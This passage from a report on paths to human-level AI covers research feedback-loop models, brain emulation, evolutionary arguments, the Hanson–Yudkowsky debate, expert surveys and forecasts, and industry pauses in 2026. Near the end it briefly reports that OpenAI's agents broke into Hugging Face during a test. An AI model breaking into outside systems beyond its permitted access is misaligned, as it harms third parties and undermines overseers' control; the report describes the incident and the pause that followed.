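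Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies would work on different tasks rather than produce five answers to the same question. Copies of one talented researcher could retrain and develop their own ideas, he said, while a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The critic accepted that the first few copies might each add almost a full researcher's work but expected each further copy to add less.

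The model can include this disagreement by having labour grow as $A^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma = 1$ if copies count fully. The exponent becomes $p = 1 + \gamma\lambda - \beta$, and the loop accelerates only if $\gamma r$ is above 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, full credit for copies gives $p = 1.2$. If $\gamma$ is 0.7, $p$ falls to 0.9, and the loop fades instead of accelerating. The time for a 32-fold gain rises from 2.5 years to 4.1. Giving copies less than full credit could therefore prevent an explosion while only delaying a finite gain.

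### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these considerations into a test. They multiply three quantities to find the strength of the loop:

1. the returns to research, $r$
2. the number of points that Epoch AI's index rises when software efficiency grows by a factor of $e \approx 2.72$
3. the proportional increase in research effort that each extra point brings.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. With $r = 1$ and about 6.5 index points, the third quantity has to be at least $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$, which is their 15% threshold.

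For the actual figure, they start from February 2025, when coding agents brought no clear gain, and end with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. They set this against a rise of 16 points on the index. The strength of the loop is then

$$1 \times 6.5 \times \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.56,$$

so it falls well short of sustaining itself. The fourfold gain is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still.

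A loop of strength 0.56 is still useful. Each improvement leads to a further improvement 0.56 times as large, which leads to another, and so on. If the strength stays constant, the total is

$$1 + 0.56 + 0.56^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.56} \approx 2.3$$

times the original gain. As long as people keep adding researchers and chips, a loop too weak to run by itself could eventually more than double the pace of software progress.

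The result depends heavily on $r$. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, $r$ is about 2.1 and the strength of the loop rises to about 1.2, which is enough for it to accelerate. But OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so research input may be growing faster than threefold a year, which would make $r$ lower.

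The loop also seems to be getting stronger, because each new model helps researchers more than the last. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March 2026 and a twelvefold one in October. If the company's models improved at 14 points a year in between, the reported gain grew by about 14% a point, just below the threshold. If they improved twice as fast, which is closer to METR's estimate, it grew by only about 7% a point. Given METR's doubts about the October polls, we can't tell from this calculation which side of the threshold the company is on.

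Even a loop that passed the test might accelerate only briefly. For example, if the low-level code that runs on chips already achieves half of the best possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, however good it is at improving such code. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of research until the slower parts limit further progress.

They also think that acceleration is more likely at first in narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, than in the broad range that most jobs require. The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software. But if the loop produced a system that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after deployment, the acceleration could quickly broaden.

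## What other routes to human-level AI are proposed?

Human-level AI could arrive even if language models stopped improving and couldn't help anyone overcome the obstacle. Researchers might emulate a brain, for example, or evolve an intelligent program. Some people expect today's systems to keep improving, but more through work and investment across the economy than through AI doing AI research.

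### Copying a brain

Chalmers's main argument for expecting human-level AI doesn't depend on any method now in use:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a system whose parts obey laws, as the parts of a heart do. Someone who believes that a non-physical mind intervenes in the brain could deny the first premise, but he sees little evidence for this. The third premise is true almost by definition, because he judges intelligence by behaviour and an emulation reproduces the brain's behaviour. Most of the difficulty is in the second premise.

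The roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) argues that copying a brain might be easier than it sounds, because it may not require any understanding of how the whole brain produces intelligence. It requires a database of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. Similarly, a programmer can make old video games run on a new computer without knowing how the games work, by writing a program that reproduces what the old processor did with its stored data.

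A copy of a brain only has to stay within the range of things the original might have done. It doesn't have to think exactly what the original would have thought. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which makes tiny differences grow.

A brain emulation has to do more than match a person's outward behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well, but if you asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

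### How far the copying has got

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, all 86 billion would fit in the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the best current chips, and the largest AI clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips. Human neurons probably need more memory, and moving signals between chips would be a serious bottleneck, but the necessary hardware is not extremely far off.

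The data are much further away. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Nobody has recorded the activity of at least 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Doing so for a human brain may be physically impossible, so researchers would have to work out what the neurons do from their structure, which they can't yet do.

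Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. Each neuron cost about $16,500 to map in the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary from the same project, predicts that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a similar fall in the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost at least $7 billion and take up to 17 years, but newer methods could produce one in about five years for $100 million.

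In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a simulated body and plans to emulate a mouse within two years. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, the model's wiring and the number of contacts between neurons come from a map of a real fly's brain, but its builders had to assume other properties. A second program predicted which chemical each contact uses, and every neuron has the same firing threshold and electrical timing because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

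The brain model still got some things right. When its designers switched on the model's sugar-detecting neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart, as it does in a fly that touches something sweet. They tested the model's predictions by activating the same cells in living flies, and some were correct.

A connectome doesn't show how connections change with learning, and the fly model keeps them fixed. A human emulation built this way could not form lasting memories, which is the weakness Patel criticises in language models. Scientists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but sceptics quoted by the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 project say there is still no convincing digital worm.

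*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that brain emulation has different bottlenecks from extending existing systems, so a stall in machine learning need not stop it. Better AI would still help. In the 1970s, researchers hoped to have a computer trace the worm's neurons, but gave up after about two years and did it by hand with photographs and coloured markers. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that reconstructing the latest map of a male fruit fly's neurons relied almost entirely on AI. That map covers about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026).

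It is not clear that brain emulation is extendible by itself, but an emulated researcher could work on other kinds of AI. At present, AI contributes much more to brain emulation than the reverse.

### Repeating evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

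In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. In one, engineers would evolve intelligence inside a computer. In the other, evolution's success shows only that the problem isn't extremely hard, and engineers may solve it by any method.

The first version needs an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's insects have about $10^{24}$ neurons, and they allow ten times as many, $10^{25}$, for all animals together. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would therefore have to perform

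$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37}$$

operations per second. Their full range, for cruder and finer models, is $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$, although their inputs seem to put the lower end nearer $10^{34}$. Even at $10^{31}$, the year's work would come to about $3 \times 10^{38}$ operations, a billion times the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

Engineers could skip much of what evolution did. They don't have to reinvent cell chemistry or an immune system, and they could select for intelligence directly, which evolution mostly didn't. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation needed by a factor of $10^5$, $10^{10}$ or $10^{25}$, and that even a rough estimate is hard to make. The method would be practical today with the largest reduction, but out of reach for a long time with the smallest.

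### Would we notice if evolution had been lucky?

Both versions assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our existence can't show this, because even if intelligence evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, everyone who wondered how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had.

How much this matters depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers. Every observer who evolved finds that evolution produced intelligence, whether that was easy or hard, so the observation favours neither hypothesis. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. There are vastly more observers if intelligence is easy to evolve, so this assumption makes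 it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence is easy to evolve.

That would rescue the evolutionary argument, and Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to it. But the same assumption implies that if you think there is any chance the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, you should be certain that it does. Many people would therefore be reluctant to use it to settle a question about biology.

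Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the assumption. Observers had to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in other lineages. Octopuses, crows and elephants are all clever, yet our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Evolution apparently produced tool use from simple nervous systems several times.

Luck could still have played a part in at least two places. In slides on the same argument, Shulman notes that the step from crow or chimpanzee to human might be the hard one, or that the common ancestor might have had an unusually extensible kind of brain.

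The timing of evolution is also some evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. Suppose intelligence required $n$ improbable steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the few planets that complete all the steps in time, the proportion that finish within the first 80% of the habitable period is about $0.8^n$. Humans appeared roughly 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. About 21% of successful planets would be this early if there were seven hard steps, but only about two in ten billion if there were 100.

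So there were probably only a few hard steps and, under the same model, probably at most one since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. However, the calculation doesn't show how hard each step was. If burglars have an hour to pick several locks and we hear only about those who open them all, a lock that normally takes ten hours will seem to have taken about as long as one that normally takes a million years.

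The evolutionary argument therefore gives moderate support to the possibility of human-level AI but very little to any particular method. Evolution now works best in combination with language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve both produce variants and select among them, but a language model proposes the changes, whereas nature relies on random mutation. This avoids much of the computation that Shulman and Bostrom calculated would be needed, because the model starts with what people have already written down. Used this way, artificial evolution is part of amplification rather than an alternative to it.

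### Many tools or one mind

Emulation and evolution are ways to build a mind. The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that a single breakthrough in building minds would matter as much as people expect. In 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which claims that its tools are so good at making better tools that it will soon outdo everyone else. Investors would be right to dismiss the claim. Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying UberTool's approach in the 1960s. Engelbart's team built early versions of the mouse, hypertext and shared editing, partly to speed up its own work. The ideas were excellent, but other people used them too, and the team did not take over the computer industry.

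Hanson thinks intelligence works in much the same way. It consists of many skills and a huge stock of knowledge, most of which somebody has to acquire piece by piece. He later compared a mind to a city. Some cities are much more successful than others, but nobody expects a scientist to discover the secret of what makes a city work and then build one that outproduces all the rest.

Hanson still thought growth could be fast. He pointed out that the world economy had doubled roughly every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years or so under industry, and he thought brain emulations might shorten the doubling time to weeks or months. But he expected the growth to be spread over many firms that traded with and copied one another.

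Yudkowsky replied most fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he argued from human evolution that improvements to a general design can bring large returns. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts. Brains had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, but it took only a few million to get from our common ancestor with chimpanzees to us. If ability depended on accumulating many separate tools, or if each gain were much harder than the last, such a short period should not have made so much difference.

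He also answered the point about trade. Countries don't get very far ahead of each other because knowledge leaks between them, but our ancestors did not share improvements to their brains with other apes. An AI project might be more like our ancestors than like a country if its most valuable discoveries changed how the AI thinks and the project didn't share them.

Hanson could reply that culture made the difference. A human raised without language or teachers would outperform a chimpanzee by much less. Shulman and Bostrom's analysis is another reason for caution about Yudkowsky's example, since it doesn't rule out one lucky event in those few million years.

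Large language models provide some evidence for each man's view. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how to build general ability. One network design, trained in one general way, learned translation, chemistry and programming, without developers writing a separate module for each and joining them together. Large hand-built stores of common-sense knowledge, which Hanson took more seriously than Yudkowsky did, contributed very little.

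Hanson was closer to right than Yudkowsky about where the ability comes from. The models needed a large part of everything people have published, thousands of engineers, and hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Progress came in many visible steps, and several companies have kept pace with one another. None of this looks like the small, secretive project that Yudkowsky considered possible in 2008.

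It is still unclear whether one project could pull far ahead of the others. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, then a company can now use its own AI to noticeably speed up its progress. This would support Yudkowsky if the company's lead kept growing, but would look more like Hanson's economy if rivals soon sped up too.

Hanson's account is therefore easy to combine with extension, and it doesn't rule out amplification. It implies that the loop runs through many companies and their customers, so no single system, and probably no single laboratory, contains all of it.

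### Automating the economy first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett developed a similar idea in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expect AI to automate most other work before AI research, roughly the reverse of the order in many forecasts.

One of their reasons is that research accounts for less economic growth than people think, while investment in equipment and buildings accounts for a great deal. Another is that research involves running equipment, managing people, and dealing with things that go wrong, as well as abstract thinking. An AI that could do all of that could do most other jobs too, so ordinary work would probably be well on the way to automation by the time AI took over research completely.

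On this account, AI companies reach human-level AI by selling less capable systems and spending the revenue on better ones. Suppose employers pay $20 trillion a year for office work and AI takes over 5% of it. If employers paid AI companies half of what they saved, the companies would receive $500 billion a year to spend on more chips and better training data about real jobs. The next systems could then take over more of the work.

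This route is still extension, but customers pay for it. It is a rival to amplification as an explanation of what drives progress, although it also contains a feedback loop, since revenue from AI pays for better AI. Barnett and Erdil later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work across the economy, so they have a stake in being right.

Events since then have not closely followed the order Erdil and Barnett described. AI companies have automated much of their own programming, while most other office work has changed far less. This doesn't refute their argument, because they were writing about the complete automation of research, and people still choose the problems and supervise the work. But amplification can begin long before automation is complete.

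Their argument is stronger for the last part of the way to human level. A system learning to program can get feedback from tests that take minutes, but somebody has to show it what a good insurance assessor does. Deployment could supply that information if customers allow developers to use it.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think all of this will take much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything.

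In the process they describe, better AI methods are only the first step. Somebody then has to turn the methods into useful products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, for example, have good reasons not to hand diagnosis over to a new model as soon as it is released.

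One reply is that slow adoption limits AI's effect on the economy but not its capabilities. A laboratory could have a human-level system while most offices still used older software. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what people know about their jobs isn't written down, so AI can learn it only through use. If so, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms will also slow AI's progress towards human level.

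The comparison with electricity is a poor guide to AI adoption in programming and AI research, where the laboratories use their own models. A laboratory can use a new model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for regulatory approval or rebuilding a factory. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew sharply within months, much faster than factories adopted electric motors.

It may be a much better guide to the rest of cognitive work. Suppose a system needs a year on hospital wards to learn the parts of a doctor's job that textbooks don't cover. Faster research can't shorten that year unless it produces a system that learns from less experience, and the year can't start until a hospital lets the system in.

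## What do researchers and forecasters expect, and what do their forecasts assume?

In a survey published in September 2026, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. In response to a differently worded question about every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2098.

AI Impacts, which has run the survey since 2016, emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey's earlier date is for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the later date is for machines that could automate every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second milestone shouldn't come after the first, let alone 56 years after it.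 The survey's designers don't know why the gap is so large.

Neither date is very informative by itself, because the answers depend so much on wording. The trend is more informative. The forecast date for AI outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. But AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024, before most of the progress described in this report. Its sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

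The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, using its much stricter standard for AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for practised forecasters. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%. The institute also scores its forecasters' accuracy as events unfold, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, which few other surveys do.

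Two surveys asked directly about extending existing systems. One is in AAAI (2025), a report by one of the main professional associations in AI, and covered 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel behind the survey thought current systems lacked long-term planning, continual learning and structured memory of past events. Although the article's title refers to language models, the survey question covered all current approaches. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people.

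The news site Cybernews put a similar question to 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that present methods are enough, and 26.2% that they might be. Yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will within five years. At least 18% must therefore have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it exists or will within five years, presumably because most of them expect the breakthrough in that time.

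### Inside and outside the laboratories

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) give the reasons behind such answers. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and personal contacts, so the counts don't represent the whole profession.

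Only two of the 25 people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of small steps, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected the deciding to be harder for AI. Anthropic's later experiment with researchers' detours gave that view some support.

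Both groups have reasons for their views. People in the labs have watched earlier objections fail, but their employers need to impress investors, and believers are more likely to take those jobs. Academics remember decades of broken promises, and one interviewee said that talking about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Both groups could be right about their own work, because a programmer's job is much easier to automate than a nurse's.

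### The argument for taking an explosion seriously

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the fast view. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that better AI acts as a larger research workforce, which produces still better AI. They expect AI to automate much more of AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

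To estimate the size of that workforce, they start with the roughly $10^{13}$ tokens a day that OpenAI's chips can generate. In one set of research tasks, a model used about $5 \times 10^5$ tokens on work that would take a person a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research instead of serving customers. If expert-level work took 100 times as many tokens, the central estimate would fall to 200,000, still far more people than any AI company employs.

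They then calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$ in the growth model, so the returns to research are about 1.4. If software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and the time this takes is

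$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^9}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}.$$

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The $\lambda$ value of 1.40 is odd, because the standard model caps $\lambda$ at 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. If $\lambda$ is capped at 1 and returns stay the same, a tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months, so the conclusion still holds. It would not hold if returns were below 1, and the 90% intervals for two of the three areas include such values.

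Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of chips for experiments might prevent an explosion, and that they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop. They also say that AI's contribution has not yet reached the level an explosion needs. They conclude that governments should require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, which would be worth knowing even if an explosion never happened.

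Their best-known forecast, that AI research projects that take months will be automated in mid-2028, extrapolates METR's time horizons and depends heavily on the doubling time. From 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would grow to nearly eleven working months by mid-2028 if it doubled every four months, but to only about six working weeks if it doubled every seven months, as it used to. At that older rate, it wouldn't reach three months until early 2029. These horizons are also for 50% success, and a company can't hand over its research to a system that fails half its projects.

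### Forecasting 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. He later pushed his own dates back. But in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, he wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

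The group's forecasts work roughly like this:

1. Extend the trend in time horizons until AI can do the programming at an AI company.
2. Estimate how much faster research would then go.
3. Use the faster pace to predict the next improvement, and repeat.

The third step strongly affects the forecast date. Suppose the programming milestone requires a horizon of a working year, or 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. If every doubling takes four months, AI reaches the milestone in July 2028. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, AI reaches it in September 2027, and if each takes 15% more, in November 2029. Two people who agree on today's measurements can therefore make forecasts more than two years apart just because they disagree about feedback.

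METR's report influenced people because it bears on that step. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, although Anthropic removed much of the evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Mother Jones notes that even in her circle, most people think such extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months. The magazine also quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much" to settle anything.

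### Why the dates differ

| Forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI can do AI research projects that take months | Mid-2028 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI outdoes strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
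| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can automate every occupation | 2098 |

Some of the spread comes from definitions. The first two milestones require only a system that is very good at AI research, while the institute's milestone requires one that is also a good tax lawyer and a good actuary, at a limited price. But definitions can't explain all of the spread. Outdoing people at every task is harder than the institute's milestone because it includes plumbing and surgery, yet researchers gave it the earlier date.

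If automated research quickly leads to systems that can learn any job, human-level AI should follow the 2027 and 2028 milestones within a few years. If it mainly leads to systems that are better at programming, the other milestones could still be decades away. Someone who expects the gains to stay narrow could therefore accept every date in the table's top two rows and still agree with the institute's experts.

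The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust a trend. Even forecasters who rely on trends can expect them to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that time horizons would grow more slowly by 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing power. Its author still thought the current rate suggested AGI in about three years.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

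Two predictions from 1965 were far too early. Good wrote that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. Nobody can score that forecast yet. Curiously, the institute's experts gave a similar date in 2026, after language models had arrived.

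Recent forecasts about particular tasks have more often been too late than too early. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, 2,778 researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune a language model by itself. All ten agents in RSI Arena did something very close to that in October 2026. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate implies about 1.7, though its range is wide enough that Greenblatt could still be right.

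The biggest surprise has come in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 81% or more. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic has cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, and work done with a person counts as AI solving the problem, the lower estimates look much too low.

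Good and Simon overestimated progress in general ability, while the recent forecasters underestimated progress on tasks that a computer can check, so their errors don't contradict each other. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to expect AI systems to do well on the next benchmark earlier than forecast, but a weaker reason to predict an earlier date for a system that can do every office job.

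### What if somebody slows down?

The AI Impacts dates hold only if science "continues undisrupted", and simple extrapolations rest on the same unstated assumption. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people might not want to build such systems or might actively prevent their development. A discussion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy gave him reason to doubt that prevention would last. They agreed that the United States wouldn't stop the work, because a foreign power might then finish it first.

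In 2026 companies paused some of their AI training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Later that month OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

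These costs were real and show that motivational defeaters are possible, but they had little visible effect on the pace of development. METR was measuring Anthropic's acceleration in the same weeks that Amodei made his appeal. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. By late November, OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

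Short pauses hardly change a forecast. If every company stopped work for a month each year, a milestone due in mid-2028 would slip by less than two months. If they all worked at half speed from the end of 2026, the milestone would slip to the end of 2029. Only a much longer or stricter slowdown would bring the fast forecasts near the survey medians.

Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, doubts companies can slow AI development by themselves, because a rival can use each week of delay to win customers and researchers. OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, disagrees. In SMARTmania's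 *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he says companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could simply stop.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. An agreement to slow development would need a way to measure its pace, and in November OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of a model's average prediction error in pretraining. Companies could compare perplexity fairly easily if they tested their models on the same text. But a company could leave its models' perplexity unchanged and still make them much more capable through reinforcement learning and better agent software, which produced much of the recent progress.
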